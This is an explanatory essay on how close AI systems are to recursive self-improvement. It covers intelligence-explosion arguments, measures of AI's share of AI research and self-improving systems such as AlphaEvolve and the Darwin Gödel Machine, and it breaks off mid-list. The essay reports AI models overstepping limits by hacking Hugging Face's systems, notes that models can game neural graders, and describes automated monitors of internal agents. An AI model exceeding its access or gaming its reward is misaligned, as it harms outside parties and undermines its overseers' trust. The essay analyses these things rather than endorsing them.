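# How close AI systems are to recursive self-improvement, and why many practitioners call superintelligence a distant risk

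## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as being close to it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. It attracts interest mostly because it might lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. It is fast if it lasts months or less, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

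For decades RSI was only a theory. By late 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research their models carried out, and commentators disagreed over whether RSI was distant, imminent or already under way. They disagreed partly about the evidence, and in large part because they used the same term for several different processes.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

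The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and all later machines to be the work of ultraintelligent machines. His argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
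2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so that people would never need to invent anything again.

The premises imply that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but an intelligence explosion follows only if each gain in intelligence also produces a comparable gain in the next design. The philosopher David Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats how much each gain contributes to the next as the open question. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before it, improvement could continue forever without passing a fixed ceiling.

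Good's argument also starts late, with a machine already more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a lower starting point, which he named "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that might begin with minimal intelligence and rewrite its own source code, without human intervention, until after many iterations it reasoned at human level or above. Humans have built on their discoveries since the invention of agriculture, but they have never been able to use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. A program could use its gains to improve its own thinking directly, so Yudkowsky argues that its abilities should grow much faster than those of humans have.

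### How a current model comes about

Today's leading systems fit the picture of a self-editing program poorly, because nobody wrote their abilities as code. A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing and code. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to questions, so that it behaves like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes several recent gains in coding and mathematics to a version of reinforcement learning in which a computer can check whether each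 answer is right.

A trained model on its own only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It reads the state of its task, takes an action such as running a program, looks at the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "harness" for everything around the model that makes this possible, including its instructions, tools and memory.

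An agent can edit its own harness, which is ordinary text and code. Improving the underlying model is harder, because the agent would have to do the work of an AI company's staff: gather data, write training code, test ideas on small models, run a large training job and evaluate the result. For current systems, full self-improvement therefore means doing AI research, which usually produces a better successor and leaves the system that did the work unchanged.

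### One term, several processes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It adds, "We are not there yet." A Scientific American report on the essay defined the term more loosely, as systems that build their successors "with little human input". LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines it as a system improving its own ability to make improvements, without mentioning human involvement. A company and its models, taken together, could meet that definition even if the company employed thousands of researchers. Investment has also loosened the use of the term. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* relays one analyst's observation that the latest batch of huge seed investments went to start-ups focused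 on the trend.

In November 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguished weak recursion from strong. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, for example, and railways carried the materials for new track. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball thinks even weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than anything yet seen. He tells the two kinds apart by who specifies the tasks. If human researchers do, following objectives set by human managers, the recursion is weak. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

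Sorting actual systems takes more than two categories. The survey by Chen and colleagues, which covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, uses two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that decides what counts as better, or the research process itself. The second is how far the loop is closed: a person may review every change, only audit the results of an automatic signal, or be absent. The survey also separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, in which the system also alters the standard or the machinery of improvement.

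AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017, shows why both axes matter. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recalls that the system used no human games, played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. No person judged the individual games, but the rules of Go determined who won, the system could not change those rules, and it improved only at Go. By the survey's definitions, that is bounded self-refinement, however fully it is automated. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues reviewed is also bounded, and in most of it a person audits the outcomes. They caution that outsiders can see what the leading companies do only through what those companies publish.

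### Four levels

These definitions mix who does the research with what happens to its speed, and considering both together helps when asking how close RSI is.

| Level | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI helps people do AI research | Records of models completing real research and engineering tasks |
| 2 | AI measurably speeds the research | Faster progress in capabilities than before, with other causes ruled out |
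| 3 | The speed-up feeds on itself | Progress that keeps accelerating over several generations of models, without faster growth in staff or computing power |
| 4 | AI designs and trains its successor with no human part | A complete development cycle, from choosing the aim to judging the result, without people |

Level 1 is ordinary practice. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. Scientific American quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describing this stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

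Evidence for Level 2 has to concern acceleration, the present rate of capability progress divided by an earlier one. Evidence of uplift, the extra work a person gets done with AI, is not enough. Uplift can be large while the models improve no faster, because the time saved in writing code may be lost waiting for code review or computing power. The best-known attempt to measure acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and human researchers remained in control throughout.

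That is a level 2 finding, with qualifications. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so readers have to take much of the finding on trust.

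Level 3 is the claim that each speed-up leads to another. Rodriguez describes the mechanism in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes on still more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner again. If a generation of models once took twelve months, a level 2 speed-up might cut that to six months and leave it there. At level 3, the time would keep falling, to four months and then perhaps two and a half.

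Most of the evidence so far is a single bend in the curve, which is not enough to distinguish these two cases. However, METR judged that AI's contribution had been growing, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether each round of gains outpaces the growing difficulty of the next.

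Level 4 is RSI in the strict sense. It corresponds to the system that builds its own successor in Anthropic's definition, and to strong recursion in Ball's. No example exists yet. One would be a model that, given a computing budget, decided what its successor should be good at, assembled the data, designed and ran the training, evaluated the result and deployed it, without anyone approving any step. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, who summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

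Levels 3 and 4 could each arrive without the other. Level 3 could arrive while people still choose the research directions, and Anthropic considers something like this, with gains compounding under human direction, the most likely course on present evidence. Level 4 could arrive without level 3 if an AI system ran the whole cycle unaided but took as long as a human team, or if each improvement was harder to make than the last.

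How close AI systems are therefore depends on the level. Level 1 has been reached. One company has probably reached level 2 for tasks with clear answers, though outsiders cannot fully check the evidence. Establishing level 3 will take several more generations of models, along with a record of what else grew over that time. For level 4, "close" is ambiguous. It may mean that little of the work still needs people, or that soon none of it will. These can differ widely, because the last part to automate may be the hardest. A laboratory that had automated 95% of its research might be a few months from level 4, or might still need an idea that nobody has had. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags far behind them in choosing goals, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures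 could close that gap.

### What strict RSI would leave open

Even if an AI system built its successor without human involvement, we still wouldn't know how much better the successor would be or how long building the next one would take.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes of machines improving machines, using an analogy with a nuclear chain reaction in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. The equivalent for AI is an "intelligence fizzle", in which easy discoveries run out and enormous further effort yields very little. If k is slightly above one, the equivalent is "intelligence combustion", a steady acceleration across the whole economy. The "intelligence explosion" that Good had in mind requires a k well above one and short delays between rounds.

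The delays matter as much as the multiplication. In the first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration, not to argue that minds behave like uranium. Still, AI research also has delays, in experiments, training runs and chip manufacturing, and these would remain even without human researchers.

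Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reach a similar position in *From AGI to ASI* by studying growth curves. They accept that recursive improvement could in principle make growth rates rise, but add that in finite systems frictions usually slow such growth early, bending it into an S-curve. They also say that nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

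Rapid self-improvement might not lead to superintelligence, which means exceeding people at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher, at a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A chain of successors trained mainly on problems with checkable answers might become extraordinary at code and mathematics but improve much less elsewhere. Salvaggio makes this point against readings of the METR report, arguing that stronger performance on verifiable tasks does not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. The opposing view is that skill at AI research is itself the general skill, because a system that has it could work on its own weak areas. Anthropic leans towards this view and expects systems capable of automated AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

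Superintelligence could also arrive without recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with further scaling, new technical paradigms and large collectives of cooperating agents, and the routes can run in parallel. A practitioner who shows that no AI system is close to building its successor on its own has therefore given a reason to doubt one route, and needs further arguments about the other three.

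## How much human work goes into building a current model?

A company that wanted to take people out of AI research would have to replace them at every stage of a long process. The teams are large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek listed about 200 contributors in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), across research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance.

Economists usually track automation with O*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. It is not detailed enough to show what is happening inside an AI company, so the research organisation Epoch AI drew up a similar list of more than 60 tasks for AI research alone (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Public evidence on whether people or AI do these tasks is uneven. Developers that publish technical reports describe their decisions in detail but reveal little about day-to-day help from AI, while the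 companies that rely most on AI publish percentages and keep the details private.

### Choosing what to try

Before any large training run, people decide what the next model should be good at, which designs to test and which experiments get computing power. A model's headline cost leaves out much of this work. DeepSeek reported that the official training of V3 took 2.788 million hours of processor time, a figure that excludes all earlier research and ablation experiments, which change or remove one component to see what it contributes.

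*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped while teaching a model to reason. One scored every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, but the researchers found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. The other used tree search, as game-playing systems do, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. In both cases, researchers had to propose the idea, build it, interpret disappointing results and decide when to stop.

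AI now does much of the building and testing. One Anthropic employee says that humans come up with the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected roughly this. They thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas, and predicted that automation would begin with coding.

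Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a good next step in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher took an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's actual choice. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

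The researcher was already known to have chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with this record would be a useful second opinion for a stuck researcher. Putting it in charge of the session could still make the research worse, depending on how often researchers choose badly, which the test did not measure.

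Faster execution has created more work in deciding what to work on. Anthropic reports having far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue, so someone has to reject more of them.

### Preparing data and designing the recipe

Pretraining starts with a vast collection of web pages, books and code, most of it repetitive or poor. People decide what counts as good text, and models have applied those decisions for several years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Llama 2 helped select the training data for its successor. Staff wrote down their quality requirements and had Llama 2 judge whether sample documents met them. They then trained a smaller classifier, which needed less computing power, on those judgements and ran it over the rest.

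Models also write some of the data. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, describes using a language model to rephrase valuable passages so that the new model could learn from them repeatedly without memorising the wording. Developers also choose the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its data and code along with its models, chose the mixture for *Olmo 3* (2025) partly by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing the results. Software can search for the best mixture once someone has chosen the candidate sources and the tests that define "best".

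The recipe also includes the network's design and the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Moonshot wanted to use a newer optimiser called Muon, which helps a model learn more from each piece of text. In a medium-sized trial, some of the network's internal values grew large enough to risk destabilising training. The team devised a correction that rescales the relevant weights whenever those values pass a limit. They then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) without any sudden jumps in error.

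A current agent might well write the code for such a correction in minutes. It is harder to hand over the work of noticing the problem in a trial, finding its cause and deciding whether to trust the fix enough to commit a very expensive run to it. METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own concerns this kind of work, although Globaia reports that researchers described "signs of life". Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, according to findings thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

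### Running and repairing the training run

A large training run keeps thousands of processors working in step for weeks, and one failure can halt them all. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 processors. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the setup. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

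Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, detected the other failures and restarted the job. So even in 2024, little of the human work in a training run was routine repair. People built the recovery software beforehand, watched for signs that the model was learning badly, and dealt with faults that nobody had anticipated.

Claude can now handle some of those unanticipated faults, as when it found the debugging flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs. Anthropic classes such work as the most open-ended coding it tracks, because the engineer does not know at the outset what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on this class reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but engineers are still needed for the roughly one in four sessions that fail. A Claude model judges each session, counting it as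 successful if the agent clearly completes the task without needing correction. The mix of work also changes from month to month, so the trend is more informative than any single value.

### Writing tasks, graders and expert examples

In reinforcement learning, people have to supply tasks and a way of scoring the attempts. DeepSeek's work on R1 shows how little human instruction this can require, and what goes wrong when there is almost none. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. It used simple rules to compare final answers in mathematics with the correct ones, and test programs to check code. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to get high scores from such a grader without doing the task well.

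R1-Zero learned to reason at length without human examples to imitate, but its answers were hard to read and mixed different languages. For the released model, DeepSeek therefore started from thousands of readable worked examples, some of which human annotators had tidied. People were still needed to make the answers suit readers, even though the checkable part of the problem had required few human judgements.

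Agents need more elaborate training tasks because they have to learn to use tools over many steps. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Language models simulated the users, and another model judged the attempts against a rubric, a written list of requirements for a good result. AI produced most of the individual tasks and verdicts, but people designed the system that generated them and the standards it applied. An error in a standard can do more damage than an error in a single example, because training repeats it across thousands of attempts.

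Where a rubric needs specialist knowledge, AI companies buy it from doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists through specialised suppliers. Reuters reported in 2025 that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for its better-known rival Scale AI. The valuation of a third, Mercor, rose from $2 billion in February 2025 to $10 billion that October. Mercor was then paying its contractors, who numbered about 30,000, a total of more than $1.5 million a day, which at that rate would come to more than $500 million a year.

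The market was growing quickly up to late 2025, but demand was shifting towards experts. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 general data annotators, while the company announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Once a model can reliably label everyday text, its developer no longer needs general annotators but still needs people who can find its mistakes in medicine or law. These figures predate the sharp rise in automation during 2026, so they don't show whether spending on experts has kept growing.

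### Evaluating and releasing the model

Most test scores come from software that runs a model on thousands of problems and counts the correct answers. People write the problems, look for errors in them and decide which results matter. AI models now do some of the grading too, as Claude does in Anthropic's studies. A model that grades related models may have the same weaknesses they do, so developers still need some checks that do not depend on it.

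High scores also don't establish that a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested six models, including the two that led its general index of capabilities, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it sets for an employee.

People decide whether to release a model and can halt its development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a decision may occupy a few executives for days, a tiny fraction of the hours that go into a model. A measure based on hours or tasks would barely count it, although it determines whether the rest of the work continues.

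### Securing chips and power

AI companies depend on suppliers, builders and electricity networks for their computing power. Epoch AI notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. People negotiate the purchases, raise the money, find sites and obtain grid connections. An AI agent can help with the analysis and paperwork, but the other parties want to deal with a company that can pay and be held to its promises.

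People also have to build and repair the data centres on site, though software can smooth out some of the swings in power demand. Meta found that when thousands of processors paused or resumed together, a data centre's demand could swing by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid.

A company must divide its chips among competing uses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6% of the computing power in its AI research to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI itself. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative. These shares reflect the priorities of the company's managers, whether people or AI ran the experiments.

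### What the shares of code measure

The best-known figures on AI's share of this work concern code. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from just over a quarter in October 2024. Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

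Companies count differently, so these percentages can't be used to rank them. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that nobody merges. The figure for merged code tends to understate Claude's share, because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of Claude's work and the code not attributed to Claude includes some that other programs generated automatically. In January 2026, a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a company-wide range of 70% to 90%. The same article cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of a sample of American code on the hosting site GitHub. AI companies evidently used AI for a much larger share of their code than the average programmer did.

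Even an exact count of the lines of code AI writes would be a poor measure of how much of the research it does. A line that sets the aim of an experiment counts the same as a line that formats a chart, and an engineer who spends a day working out what to build and then has Claude write it contributes no lines. Reading results, arguing about their meaning and abandoning a project produce little or no code.

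People also want more code when AI makes it easier to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, and without Claude it would probably never have been done. The fixes raised AI's share of the code but didn't replace any work that people were already doing.

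Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses a limiting case to relate code to research output more precisely. Suppose half the time on a project goes into coding and half into everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI reduced the coding time to zero, each project would take half as long, so the team could complete at most twice as many projects and write twice as much code. More generally, if coding takes a share *c* of the time, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *c*).

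The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Faster coding alone could explain this only if engineers had previously spent at least seven-eighths of their time writing code (*c* ≥ 7/8). If they spent less, either AI also sped up their other work or each project now uses more code, in which case part of the increase is extra volume. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa presents his modelling as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

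### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see how far AI is building the next version of itself. The index rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from AL0 to AL5, which Epoch AI devised.

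| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | AI has no part, or gives limited help | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | Roughly two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously, with no person involved | None in any measured area |

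Anthropic published the 26% and a combined share of over 90% for AL3 and above. The other shares follow from these two figures. In February 2026, the share at AL4 was below 1%.

On this scale, "leads" has a weaker meaning than in ordinary English, where whoever leads a project decides its direction. Claude "leads" a task even if a person chooses the goal, gives it a short description, checks the result and rejects it. The 26% is therefore compatible with people setting the direction of all the research. At AL5, the system would have to notice a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without anyone's involvement.

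People can also supervise AI agents without watching them work. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system examined the work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. These safety checks are separate from an engineer's judgement of whether a task has been done well. With so many agents, though, people can follow only a small part of the agents' work.

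The index's reliability depends partly on how Anthropic built it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and listed about 15,000 tasks. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

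Anthropic's own models thus did both the investigating and the rating. They might give too much credit to work that resembles their own, or miss a decision that someone made in conversation and never wrote down. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Consistent bias in the raters would distort the level more than the trend, so the rise from under 1% is better evidence than the 26%.

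Surveying employees instead has its own problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to judge how much AI has helped them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (astrangeattractor) describes a proposal to combine several imperfect measures, including how researchers spend their time and how research budgets are split between staff and equipment. Of these, time records would come closest to showing how much human work remains. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as the index.

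Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index gives some support to the first forecast, since about two-thirds of the work was already at AL3 and would need to rise only one level. When many tasks are just below a threshold, a modest improvement in the model can move a lot of them past it at once. This also makes the index an unreliable measure of underlying ability. And we can't estimate a growth rate for AL5 from six months of growth at AL4, because the measured share at AL5 was still zero.

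### Work that people keep by choice

Anthropic's index records who does a task, which can differ from who could do it. The company expects its figures to change if AI developers agree to slow down, even though such an agreement would not make Claude less capable. People remain involved for several reasons, only some of which would disappear as AI improves.

| Human work | Main reason people do it | What would end it |
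|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Models are worse at it | Better judgement in models |
| Writing specialist examples and rubrics | Models still make mistakes that experts can find | Models that experts can no longer correct |
| Reviewing code | Reviewers catch some errors, and the company wants assurance | More reliable automated checks, and a decision to trust them |
| Approving a release or stopping a run | The company wants people to be accountable | A change of policy or law |
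| Contracting for chips and power | Other parties require a responsible buyer | New legal and commercial arrangements |

Anthropic's automated reviewer reads every proposed code change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. The two-thirds it would have missed are a reason to keep human reviewers, but the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result also shows the limits of human review. As Claude writes more code, reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and the company has a growing incentive to let some changes through without a person reading them.

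If people approve a research step only as a precaution, a manager could quickly remove the approval, and research would continue much as before, with less protection against errors and misconduct. Removing the people who choose research directions would make the research worse, according to Anthropic's own account of Claude's weaknesses. Only this second kind of dependence on people shows that AI systems still lack the technical ability to build their successors. Most published measures, including the index, combine the two kinds.

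## What do today's self-improving systems change about themselves?

Some systems already improve themselves without a person approving each change. Most of them change only one part of an AI system, which may be the model's weights, the harness around the model, or a program that helps train other models.

In today's self-improving systems, a model proposes a change, an evaluator scores the result, and the system keeps the changes that score well. People choose the evaluator, and in nearly all published systems, the system cannot alter it.

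| System | What changes | What decides that a change is better | What people fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | The model's weights | An answer key | The problems, the answers and the training method |
| Self-rewarding models (2024) | The model's weights, and with them its judgement | The model's own ratings | The objective and the training method |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A program that people select | An automatic test | The problem and the test |
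| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's own harness code | Coding benchmarks | The underlying model, the benchmarks and the search rules |
| Autoresearch (March 2026) | A training script | The trained model's error on held-out text | The agent and the measure of error |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Harness code, including the part that proposes changes | Scores on set tasks | The underlying model, the tasks and the search rules |

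A loop like this is recursive only if earlier changes make the system better at finding later ones. If the same proposer makes every change, the loop can run for hundreds of rounds without the proposer becoming more skilled, and later rounds usually have fewer easy gains left to find. Researchers can test for recursion by running the loop twice, once as designed and once with the original proposer kept in place.

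### Training on a model's own answers

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is an early, simple example of a self-improving system. A model attempts a set of problems and writes out its reasoning. The system keeps the attempts whose final answers match the answer key, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the process with the new model.

Later rounds benefit from earlier ones because a stronger model solves problems it previously failed, which gives it harder examples to train on. The gains end when the model has solved every problem it can. Checking answers against a key also doesn't separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues describe a successor, ReST-MCTS\*, that scores the intermediate steps for this reason.

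A self-rewarding model writes several responses, rates them itself without an answer key, and trains to produce more responses like the ones it rated highly. In principle this is more recursive than STaR, since training might improve both the model's answers and its ratings. But the same weights produce and rate the responses, so the model tends to make the same mistakes in both tasks. Tan and co-authors, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that rewards tied to a model's confidence are too high for the errors it is most confident about. Training then reinforces those errors.

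More recent systems also generate the problems they train on. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the Challenger, learns to write problems at the edge of what another copy, the Solver, can do. Both improve without human-written tasks. This works well where a program can check the answers, but the Challenger can settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it rewards, which leaves the Solver with little new to learn.

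Even a sound test doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues report a study of reinforcement learning on code in which the model's success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests measured real success. Researchers also disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or draws out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If it mostly draws out existing abilities, repeating it will bring smaller and smaller gains until someone trains a better base model.

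### Improving the programs that train models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. A language model edits existing programs, an automatic evaluator runs each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further edits. An earlier system of this kind, FunSearch, found new constructions for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line.

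AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It has also improved Google's AI infrastructure, including data-centre scheduling and chip circuits. In the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Philipp Schmid (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. A kernel is a small program that performs one of the heavy calculations on a chip, so the total time saved depends on how much of the training time that kernel takes. If it took a tenth, a 23% speed-up would shorten training by about 2%.

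A Gemini model proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so a faster kernel helps Google train the next model to propose them. This loop is recursive, but each cycle takes a whole generation of models. The effect is also indirect, because the faster kernel makes the next model cheaper to train but no better at writing kernels. The chip also limits how fast a kernel can run.

Small gains can still add up. Genewein and colleagues note that AI algorithms have improved largely through many incremental changes, with breakthroughs contributing less. Program search suits this kind of progress, and its targets have moved closer to the core of AI research. For example, Chen and colleagues describe POISE, a 2026 system that searches for new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models.

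Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler version of the idea in March 2026. His autoresearch program gives an agent a training script and repeats four steps:

1. The agent edits the script.
2. The script trains a small model for a few minutes.
3. The program measures the model's validation loss, its error on text that it did not see in training.
4. The program keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise discards it.

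Karpathy applied it to nanochat, his small open-source project for training a chatbot. According to Schmid, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that carried over to another training setup. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Prime Intellect, an AI company, later ran the same loop for 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline.

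The agent achieved the 11% saving on a project that its author had already tuned, and it needed no help with individual experiments. For comparison, Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. Matching one year of that progress would take nine or ten successive savings of 11%.

Autoresearch is also not recursive by itself. The agent that edits the script is a large commercial model, while the model it improves is a small one that could not do the agent's job. By the last experiment, the agent had a better script and a record of what had failed, but its underlying ability was the same. To make the process recursive, a company would have to apply the discoveries when training the agent's successor.

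### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any useful change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent and builds up an archive of modified versions:

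1. **Start.** The system tests an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and places it in the archive. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files.
2. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants.
3. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed, then describes one general improvement.
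4. **Modify.** The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
5. **Test.** The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts a further 140.
6. **Keep or discard.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.
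7. **Repeat.** The system returns to step 2 until it has completed 80 iterations.

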